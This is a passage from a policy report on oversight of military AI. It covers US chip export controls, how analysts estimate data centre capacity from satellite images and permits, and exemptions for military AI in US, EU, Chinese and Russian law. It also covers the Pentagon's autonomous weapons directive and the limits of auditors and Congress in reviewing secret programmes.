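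The rule that took effect on 19 November covers rented computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in countries under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China and Russia. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls, says the aim is to stop customers getting around existing limits through third countries. The rule's effectiveness will depend on how well data centre operators can identify their customers. A small military laboratory might also rent too little computing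 to count as "significant".

China's own factories can't yet make up the difference. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures (11 × 9) puts Huawei's computing output at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

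Imports could increase China's computing power much faster than domestic chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, calculates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

These shortages limit China as a whole more than they limit the PLA. One percent of Horinger's estimated capacity equals about 800 H100s, 50 times the number requested in May 2025 by the PLA laboratory mentioned earlier. Beijing could supply its armed forces with scarce chips before commercial laboratories get any. The controls probably affect the PLA mainly indirectly, through commercial developers, as McFaul and Bresnick describe.

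### How analysts read a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how to estimate a site's capacity from public evidence. Analysts usually learn of a site from news, company announcements or existing databases, and then look for it in satellite images. Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment:** rows of boxes with fans, on the roof or beside the building. Their type, number and size indicate how much heat they can remove.
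- **Backup generators:** usually diesel units in a line along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** the equipment that connects the site to the electricity grid. American substations are generally in the open, but Chinese ones are often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

Cooling is the most useful of these because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* stresses how hard it is to hide the chillers at a large site. One such site, OpenAI's centre in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the people of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

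Repeated satellite images also show when a building starts operating. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. By June 2025 Epoch AI judged that the first building was running, partly because the images showed coloured smears on its cooling fans. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves a smear. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not count it because there was a crane overhead and no water vapour. Epoch AI counted it in May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building raised the site's estimated capacity from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents by August.

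Permits can give exact numbers that images can't. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the generators' number and power, the owner and the planned buildings. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI measured seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

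The method can also produce large errors. When analysts mistook one type of cooling unit for another at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, their model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Many Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Estimates based on generators can also be too low, because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use.

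Epoch AI compares sources where it can. Six sources put the power of each building at Abilene between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Others would have some trouble repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating power but does not explain in detail how to read the satellite images.

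Much less of this evidence is available for a military site. The operator has no reason to announce it, and a foreign government does not have to publish its permits. American bases generally have to follow the same air pollution rules as other polluters, although the president can exempt them. A power plant on the base could remove the need for a large grid connection, but gas turbines are visible and normally need an air permit. American sites are therefore easier to document than Chinese or Russian ones, and a longer list of known American sites is partly a result of better records.

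### From 100 megawatts to a number of chips

Suppose analysts conclude from cooling equipment that an unidentified data centre can draw 100 MW in total. Epoch AI's formulas can turn that into a number of chips, given these assumptions:

- The building uses 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment alone. This ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), is Epoch AI's default for operators other than the largest cloud companies.
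- Every AI chip is an Nvidia B200 with a rated power of 1.2 kilowatts (kW), in the company's 72-chip racks.
- Each chip needs 1.74 times its own power once its share of processors, memory, networking and other computing equipment is included.
- The racks are full, and the builder sized the cooling for that load.

The first step removes the power that goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses:

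computing power = 100 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71.4 MW

The second divides the rest by the power needed for each chip:

number of chips = 71,400 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 34,000

With a PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's default for companies such as Google and Amazon, the answer would be about 40,000.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For 34,000 chips, that gives a range of about 24,000 to 48,000. The true number would be outside that range about one time in five, even if every chip were a B200.

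Assuming the wrong chip type can cause a larger error. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One B200 equals about 2.5 H100s. The rates per megawatt for the three real sites below are Epoch AI's estimate of each site's computing divided by its estimate of the site's electrical power for computing. The Omaha figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026).

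| Chips assumed | H100-equivalents per MW | Total for 71.4 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 480 | 34,000 |
| Huawei chips, as at Bayin Ulanqab | 560 | 40,000 |
| Google chips, as at Omaha | 840 | 60,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,210 | 86,000 |

The same power could therefore support 2.5 times as much computing with B200s as with the mix at Horinger. Allowing for the error in the power estimate too, the range is about 24,000 to 121,000 H100-equivalents. Knowing the country and the operator would narrow it considerably, because a new Huawei site is unlikely to be full of Nvidia's latest chips. But some of the inputs come from reports rather than images. Satellite images can't show whether racks are empty, so at Horinger Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the rack space is in use, based on a reported figure for the surrounding district.

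### What the building doesn't reveal

Outsiders often do not know who uses a site, even when they are fairly certain of its size. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha centre "speculative", although Google owns the chips and the United States has good public records. AI companies rent space from one another under private contracts, and the customer can change without any change to the building.

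Outsiders also learn little about a data centre's use from its location. A commercial customer's chatbot might run on Army land at Fort Bliss, while a military planning tool might run in a cloud company's building hundreds of miles away. In images, both sites look like a large shed beside rows of chillers. Heat and electricity use can indicate how hard the machines are working but not what they are doing, because a model that summarises medical records can use as much power as one that ranks targets.

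Many military uses are also too small for outsiders to find. The 16 H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted would draw about 33 kW with cooling, assuming the same PUE as in the example above. That is roughly as much as five home chargers for electric cars. Epoch AI's database focuses on large sites and covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing (range 30% to 79%). It can miss many centres below 100 MW, and a military AI programme could do most of its work in centres of that size.

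A state that wanted to hide a larger programme could spread it over several small sites, put it in buildings with another purpose or rent capacity from a company. Each option has drawbacks. Chips spread across sites are harder to use together to train a very large model, and sharing a building brings in more people who might talk. Running and adapting existing models is therefore easiest to hide, and all three armed forces appear to do this most.

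Governments have better tools than private researchers, including sharper satellites, intercepted communications and informants. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its chips without systematic information about who the customers are, and expresses hope that American agencies secretly have a credible estimate. An intercepted message might identify the user of a particular data centre, but the agency that obtained it would be reluctant to expose the source by publishing it. Other countries would then have to decide whether to believe the agency's account.

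## How laws and treaties exempt military AI

A law could require armed forces to disclose which AI tools they use and how they tested them, which nobody can learn from a photograph of a data centre. American rules require civilian agencies to disclose this information but exempt most military and intelligence systems. The main European and Chinese AI rules also exempt them. Depending on how an exemption is worded, the same model can be subject to a rule in one office and exempt in another.

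### National security systems in American law

The American exemption depends on the term "national security system", which comes from the federal law on information security. NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces the definition. It covers computer systems that an agency uses or operates, and systems that a contractor runs for it. A system can qualify in two ways:

- **By function:** it involves intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, command of military forces or equipment that is part of a weapon, or it is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions".
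- **By protection:** the government guards it at all times under its procedures for classified information.

In the U.S. Code's *Title 44 Public Printing and Documents*, only the clause about systems critical to a mission excludes routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel. Payroll software on a secret network still counts as a national security system because it is protected as classified.

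The White House budget office (OMB) sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. Its current memo, M-25-21 (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*), requires agencies to list their AI uses every year. For "high-impact" AI, which strongly affects people's rights or safety, they must also test the system before use, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. An agency that waives any of these practices must publish the waiver and a justification, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

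None of this applies to AI that is "a component of a National Security System". M-25-22, a companion memo on buying AI, has the same exemption. So did the Biden administration's memos, according to another law firm's summary, Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also excludes all AI within the intelligence agencies from the inventories, even AI that only schedules meetings.

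It is less clear how the exemption applies to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. M-25-21 should apply when staff use the portal to fill in travel forms, because that is routine administration. But the portal's security authorisation is Impact Level 5, which the Pentagon also uses for unclassified national security systems, so some uses of the same chatbot could be exempt while others are not.

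### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

Until June 2026, the exempt systems had their own AI rules. In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25 (White House (2024)), with a classified annex. The White House also issued a public rulebook to accompany it, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which covered every federal use of AI that OMB's memo did not. The uses it banned included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and removing humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It allowed other high-risk uses with safeguards and required agencies to keep a list of those uses.

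Trump ended this arrangement on 5 June 2026. His memorandum NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), rescinds Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but NSM-25 had ordered it, so the framework has almost certainly been rescinded too. Trump told OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems, to write a replacement that matched M-25-21 as far as they thought appropriate. They had 90 days, until 3 September. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish the new policy, and no public version seems to exist.

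The public rules for AI on exempt systems are therefore mostly general for now. Under NSPM-11, agencies must test their AI and keep it reliable and controllable. They may not use it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance rule adds little to existing law. Biden's framework banned particular uses, which gave an inspector something definite to look for. EPIC, a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. One of the old bans survives in weaker form in the defence act for fiscal 2025, in which Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise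 human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Cybersecurity rules impose more specific duties. A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed the *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). Agencies must protect these systems at least as well as NIST's civilian standards require, unless the committee decides otherwise. They must also report serious incidents and update an inventory of their national security systems every year. The inventory goes to the director of the National Security Agency rather than to the public, and it only has to count the systems, so an agency could comply without recording which of them contain AI.

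Congress has added a duty that applies regardless of the type of network. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year, so a powerful system with a few dozen users could go unassessed. They also note that the law sets no minimum level of performance.

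### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense has a separate rule for weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not.

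Russia's drones illustrate the directive's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, although the directive doesn't bind Russia. The Molniya follows an object that its operator has marked, so it would be semi-autonomous. A V2U that searched a road for vehicles and attacked one would be autonomous, even if its crew had chosen the road. If the crew had instead loaded a picture of one building for it to attack, the same drone would probably be semi-autonomous.

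Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, twice. Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place. At the first review they check, among other things, that:

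- the design lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- the weapon will stop, or ask an operator, if it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area
- there are plans for realistic testing, including against an enemy's countermeasures
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

At the second review, reviewers look for test results, trained operators, a final legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

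Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by shooting at incoming objects rather than people. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers, are also exempt. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the process doesn't cover early research either. The deputy secretary of defense can waive one or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

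A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change "substantially". That may be easy to judge for a missile, but it is much harder for a drone whose developers retrain its recognition software every few weeks, because many small updates could add up to a different weapon even if no single update counts as substantial.

The directive's biggest gap for AI is that it does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or "systems that are not weapon systems". Maven can rank targets and suggest which aircraft should strike them, but it carries no weapons, so on an ordinary reading it is outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill is narrower and would require guidelines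 for AI that recommends targets or plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive doesn't use that phrase. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads it as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. After that, the weapon may choose its own targets. The directive therefore sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons but contains no general ban on them.

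The Pentagon wrote the directive and can revise it. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update by 3 September and annual reviews after that. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned of the risks to American and allied troops from a rushed revision, and asked what the Pentagon would do if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The January 2023 text seems to be the latest public version.

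Congress has so far let the Pentagon decide the directive's content and asked for information about it. Recent defence acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, yearly reports until the end of 2029 and, since fiscal 2026, written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. It goes to congressional committees, so the public may still learn very little. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

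The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If enacted, a future defense secretary could no longer drop the standard alone. But the phrase would be as vague in law as it is in the directive, and the draft does not directly address the waiver.

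### The European clauses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed civilian AI law in force. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who does the work, so it can cover a private contractor but doesn't cover everything an army does, such as running a canteen. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

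The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the act's preamble, the act applies to a company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, and to anyone who uses a military system for policing, even temporarily. It does not apply to a civilian product when an army uses it for defence, even if the product has not been modified.

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 members, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. Article 3 contains two exemptions. States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty, and this exemption has no such condition. An intelligence agency's surveillance tool would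 come under the national security exemption and an army's targeting software under the defence exemption.

None of the three states belongs to the EU, but these clauses still affect them. The United States signed the Council of Europe treaty in 2024 but isn't bound to apply it without ratifying it. Russia was a member of the Council until 2022, and China never has been. American and Chinese companies also sell models in Europe. A separate chapter of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful ones, to test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The military exemption in Article 2(3) covers AI systems and does not mention models, so a developer keeps its duties for a model on the European market even if the Pentagon or the PLA also uses it.

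Other countries have followed the European wording. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts AI solely for defence or national security. An American or Chinese negotiator can fairly say that even governments with strict AI laws have not applied them to their armed forces.

### China and Russia

China's best-known AI rules, the Interim Measures on generative AI, contain no military exemption because they apply only to companies and others that offer services to the public in mainland China. They have been in force since August 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, enforces them with other civilian ministries. Developers of influential public chatbots have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't cover organisations that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public, such as a PLA unit that runs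 DeepSeek on a network with no internet connection or a car factory that uses it only for its own staff.

Broader Chinese laws do mention the armed forces. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. The commission also makes regulations that apply within the armed forces, and it doesn't have to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published laws whether the PLA has detailed internal rules on testing AI or almost none. The commission also commands the troops who must follow its rules. The Pentagon likewise wrote Directive 3000.09 for its own forces, but it has published the directive and must tell Congress when it changes.

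Russia has fewer civilian AI rules from which to exempt its armed forces. Its largely civilian AI strategy, which Putin revised in 2024, sets goals for research, computing and training. A 2020 law on experimental legal regimes does almost the opposite of the EU's act, letting companies test technologies such as driverless vehicles and medical software under temporarily relaxed rules. The economy ministry coordinates most of these trials. A 2024 amendment requires participants to insure against harm their AI causes.

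The defence ministry does not need such a trial to develop a weapon. It works under defence and secrecy laws, and its own officials and the president decide what it may use. A Russian company testing a delivery drone may therefore have to meet published conditions and buy insurance, but no comparable requirements are public for the developers of the V2U.

### User, purpose or network

The exemptions depend on three different facts, and each is open to a different kind of mistake or abuse.

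| What triggers the exemption | Examples | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The user | US intelligence agencies in OMB's inventories; the PLA under China's data and network laws | Covers harmless office tools along with secret ones |
| The purpose | EU AI Act; Council of Europe treaty; "by function" in the US definition | The purpose can change without any change to the software |
| The network | "By protection" in the US definition | Moving a system can remove duties |

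An exemption based on the user is the easiest to apply, because it only requires knowing which agency, such as the CIA, is using the system. An exemption based on purpose is fairer in principle, since it follows the reason for the exemption, but the agency that wants the exemption is usually the one that judges the purpose. A test based on which network a system runs on needs little judgment once the system is in place, but it gives officials some incentive to put awkward projects on classified networks. The ban on classifying information to hide wrongdoing is only a weak check on this.

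China's generative AI measures use a fourth test, under which the rules cover a service if the public can use it, regardless of who built it.

### One model, from public release to a classified network

Suppose an American company releases a new language model for sale in the United States and Europe, and the Pentagon later adopts it. The table lists the duties that apply at each step.

| Step | Duties that fall away | Duties that remain or begin |
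|---|---|---|
| 1. The company releases the model | None | EU rules for general-purpose models; state transparency laws |
| 2. A civilian agency uses it to assess benefit claims | None | M-25-21: public inventory, testing, appeals, published waivers |
| 3. Pentagon staff use it for travel forms | Appeals and other high-impact duties, because the task is low-risk | M-25-21's general rules, if the portal is not a national security system |
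| 4. Engineers install a copy on a secret network | All of M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Cybersecurity rules; NSPM-11; the 2028 assessment, if it has enough users |
| 5. A headquarters uses that copy to rank targets | None further | The law of armed conflict |
| 6. A contractor builds it into a drone that picks its own targets | None further | Directive 3000.09: two senior reviews and legal review |

At step 1, the American government's own check is a voluntary scheme for assessing the cyber abilities of frontier models, set up by an executive order of 2 June (Fudan University, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*, 2026). California and New York have passed laws that require some disclosure from the largest developers.

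The sharpest drop comes at step 4, where the public loses its main ways of learning about the government's use of the model, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Some of the company's remaining duties also become hard to carry out. European rules require the developer of a very powerful model to track and report serious incidents, but the developer may never hear about an incident inside a closed American network.

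Some dangerous uses of AI carry fewer duties than less dangerous ones. Ranking targets at step 5 could lead to many more deaths than a mistaken benefit decision at step 2, yet far fewer published AI rules apply to it. The strict procedure applies again at step 6, because the software is now part of a weapon. If the military used the same model for a cyberattack, the directive would not apply, even if the attack shut down a hospital.

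The developer of a Chinese model such as Qwen has to register the public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration, but a PLA unit could run the open-weight version internally and go straight from step 1 to step 4.

### What the law of armed conflict still requires

The exemptions described above all come from laws about AI, and none of them removes the law of armed conflict, which governs attacks whatever technology an army uses. Commanders must distinguish between civilians and military targets. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, including checking that a target is what they think it is. In the strike on the school in Minab, a recommendation from Maven would not have relieved anyone of the duty to check the target.

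Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. China joined the protocol in 1983. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1989, and Russia remains bound by it.

The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Directive 3000.09 extends this requirement to semi-autonomous weapons and to modifications. A weapon that skips the senior review still needs a legal review, because the waiver does not lift the armed services' separate duty to have their lawyers review weapons. The directive on the Pentagon's law of war programme, one of the rules behind these reviews, was evidently still in use in June 2026, when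 *DTM 26-001* (2026), a Department of War memo on public statements about casualties, cited it.

Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its weapons reviews or show them to anyone, so China and Russia could be doing thorough reviews or none. It is also unclear how far the duty to review extends to software that only advises. A targeting program could count as a "means or method of warfare", and many lawyers think it should if commanders rely on it to choose whom to attack. But a state can take the narrower view and review only the missile, not the program that helps choose its target.

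No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them at the UN for more than a decade, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums still have no agreed definition. China has proposed a narrow definition that would cover a weapon only if it could not be stopped once launched, among other criteria, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside it. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough.

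### Are the exemptions justified?

The strongest argument for the exemptions is the need for secrecy. If a public inventory listed software for tracking a certain type of submarine, the submarine's owner would know what to change. Almost nobody disputes this, but it only justifies withholding information from the public. An agency can still keep a secret inventory, test a system in secret and explain a waiver to people with clearances. Trump's cybersecurity policy already requires agencies to keep an inventory that the public can't see.

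The argument from speed is harder to judge. Hegseth argues in his January strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An army that waits a year for paperwork may face an enemy with better software, but Directive 3000.09 already allows waivers in urgent cases. The claim that safeguards cause long delays is mostly an assertion, because the Pentagon has not published figures on how long its reviews take or how many weapons they have delayed.

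Governments also say that the armed forces have their own law. The preamble to the EU's act gives this as a reason for Article 2(3), calling public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. This argument is convincing for combat, because an army cannot give enemy soldiers notice and a right of appeal, but much less convincing for the other uses these exemptions cover. The law of armed conflict doesn't regulate how an intelligence agency searches its own citizens' data in peacetime, or how an army uses AI to decide which soldiers to promote. Privacy and employment laws may apply there, but they rarely require anyone to test the software.

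Critics mainly object that general-purpose AI makes it hard to distinguish military from civilian systems. The EU's lawmakers included the word "exclusively" to address this, and it does keep products sold to both markets under the act. But an army can still buy the civilian product and use it for defence, and that use is exempt.

The other objection is that agencies decide for themselves whether they are exempt. In the United States a statute sets the definition, so an agency can't invent its own. Courts can also reject a claim of exemption. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain could not exempt a law on telephone data from EU law just by citing national security. But people can't challenge a system's exemption unless they know the system exists, and even the US government is unsure whether some systems qualify. Trump's cybersecurity policy ordered a working group to determine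 which systems in civilian agencies are national security systems.

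## What auditors and legislatures can see inside secret programmes

An agency can put its AI on an exempt network to avoid the public rules, but its own government's testers, auditors and legislators can still look at it. In the United States, they have legal power to examine almost any military AI project. They have published plenty of criticism of how the Pentagon counts, buys and staffs its AI, but much less about whether particular systems work. China and Russia also have officials with access to secret programmes, though most of what outsiders hear about their work concerns corruption and disloyalty.

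### One project and the people who may check it

If the Pentagon installed a commercial language model on a secret network and adapted it to rank targets for a headquarters, six kinds of reviewer could examine it.

| Reviewer | When they usually look | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's own testers | During development and after big updates | They work for the managers who have to deliver it |
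| Operational test office | Before the military fields it widely | Few staff; small projects may escape its list |
| Pentagon inspector general | After a complaint, or in a planned audit | The defense secretary can stop some inquiries |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | When Congress asks | Each secret programme needs separate access |
| Armed services and appropriations committees | Every year, with the budget | They rely mainly on what the Pentagon tells them |
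| Intelligence committees | When an intelligence agency runs or funds it | They may not follow the tool into military operations |

The programme's testers first run the software on past cases with known answers. They can count, for example, how often it classifies a civilian building as a military one. The operational test office has the harder job of finding out how well ordinary troops do with the tool in realistic conditions. A model that makes few mistakes in a laboratory can do worse in a headquarters where tired staff accept whatever it suggests.

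Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after complaints that the armed services tested their own weapons too leniently. Its director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary and is legally entitled to the Pentagon records the job requires, including classified ones. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 civilians and service members to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that much of its work was redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With so few people, the office has to choose between overseeing a modest software purchase and overseeing a new missile or warship.

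The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and interview staff. By law, the defense secretary may block an inquiry that needs access to operational plans, intelligence matters or certain other secrets, but must then explain the decision to Congress. Using this power would do a secretary some political damage, so the power probably matters less than who holds the inspector's job. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others across the government.

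GAO, which audits the government for Congress, can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It generally begins work because a committee or a law has asked it to, so someone in Congress must first suspect that a targeting aid should be examined.

The committees have the most power because they can withhold money. This works best with yearly funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved part of the Pentagon's one-time request into its regular bill, so the Pentagon would have to ask for that money every year. Lawmakers also use smaller punishments. The Senate's version of the defence bill contains many new reporting requirements, and it restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

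Congress sometimes can't tell whether the Pentagon has followed an order. The defence act for fiscal 2026 told the department to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April to prepare for advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the committee by the end of June. The act gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and did not require the Pentagon to announce that the committee had met. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. Similarly, the Pentagon must tell Congress how long it expects a waiver for autonomous weapons to last, but it doesn't have to send an update if it extends one.

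### How special access narrows the circle

If officials moved the targeting aid into a special access programme, the same bodies would keep their powers, but fewer of their people could use them. The Pentagon normally has to notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts such a programme, and it reports on existing ones every year. The defence secretary can limit information about the most sensitive programmes, known as "waived" programmes, to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Those members may then have to judge a machine learning system with few or no aides and without asking an outside specialist.

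Both GAO and the inspector general have staff who work on special access programmes, but the people who run each programme's security keep its access list. An audit team may therefore have to ask the office it is auditing for access.

Special access restrictions can also apply to only part of a project. The Pentagon might place a sensor that feeds the targeting aid under special access while leaving the ranking software at the ordinary secret level. A tester without access to the sensor could measure how often the software was wrong, but could not tell whether faulty sensor data had caused the errors.

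More AI may soon run inside these programmes. In May a House subcommittee proposed a plan to modernise the Pentagon's top secret and special access networks, including their computing infrastructure for AI. The proposal is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an early draft of part of the defence bill.

### What the auditors have found

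The Pentagon has had trouble counting its AI projects. A 2021 inventory listed at least 685 but left out classified ones. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticised the process for compiling that inventory and found that the department's AI strategies did not fully describe the resources it would need. The Pentagon also had no guidance that clearly divided responsibility for AI among its organisations.

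The following year GAO looked at the Pentagon's AI purchasing and staffing. FEDweek reported that many parts of the department were already buying or building AI, but that the department had issued no department-wide guidance on how to acquire it and had not assigned anyone to define and identify its AI workforce. The Pentagon had identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientists, but could not say with confidence how many people worked on AI or where it was short of them.

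GAO examined purchasing again in April 2026, reviewing 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon and several civilian departments, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials said they had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals and that AI costs were hard to understand. The agencies did not regularly collect or share lessons from earlier purchases. Federal agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, GAO noted, so they were repeating these mistakes on a growing number of contracts.

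Thirteen purchases are too few to support a percentage for the whole government, and some of them were civilian. The findings are still credible for the Pentagon because they match what GAO had found there three years earlier. Officials who can't find an expert to assess an unclassified proposal will hardly find it easier when the expert also needs a clearance and a place on an access list.

The inspector general has examined the systems more directly. A June 2020 audit found that military offices and contractors working on AI had not consistently used basic security controls, such as strong passwords and checks for unusual network activity. The audit is old and covered data protection rather than the quality of the AI, but it shows that an inspector with access can find a specific fault and publish it without revealing what the software is for.

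On 16 November 2026 the inspector general reported that the Pentagon had failed its full financial audit for the ninth year in a row. According to *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, 14 of the department's 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11 the year before. Those 14 units hold 56% of its assets and 86% of its liabilities. The Pentagon has 149 financial management systems, some running on 50-year-old code. Congress has given it until fiscal 2028 to pass.

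A failed audit means that auditors couldn't confirm that the department's accounts were reliable, which makes it harder to work out what any one project has cost. It doesn't mean that money for AI has gone missing. Even if the department passed in 2028, Congress wouldn't learn from the audit whether the targeting aid works. The public still couldn't trace secret spending, because federal accounting rules have, since 2018, let agencies alter their published statements to protect classified information.

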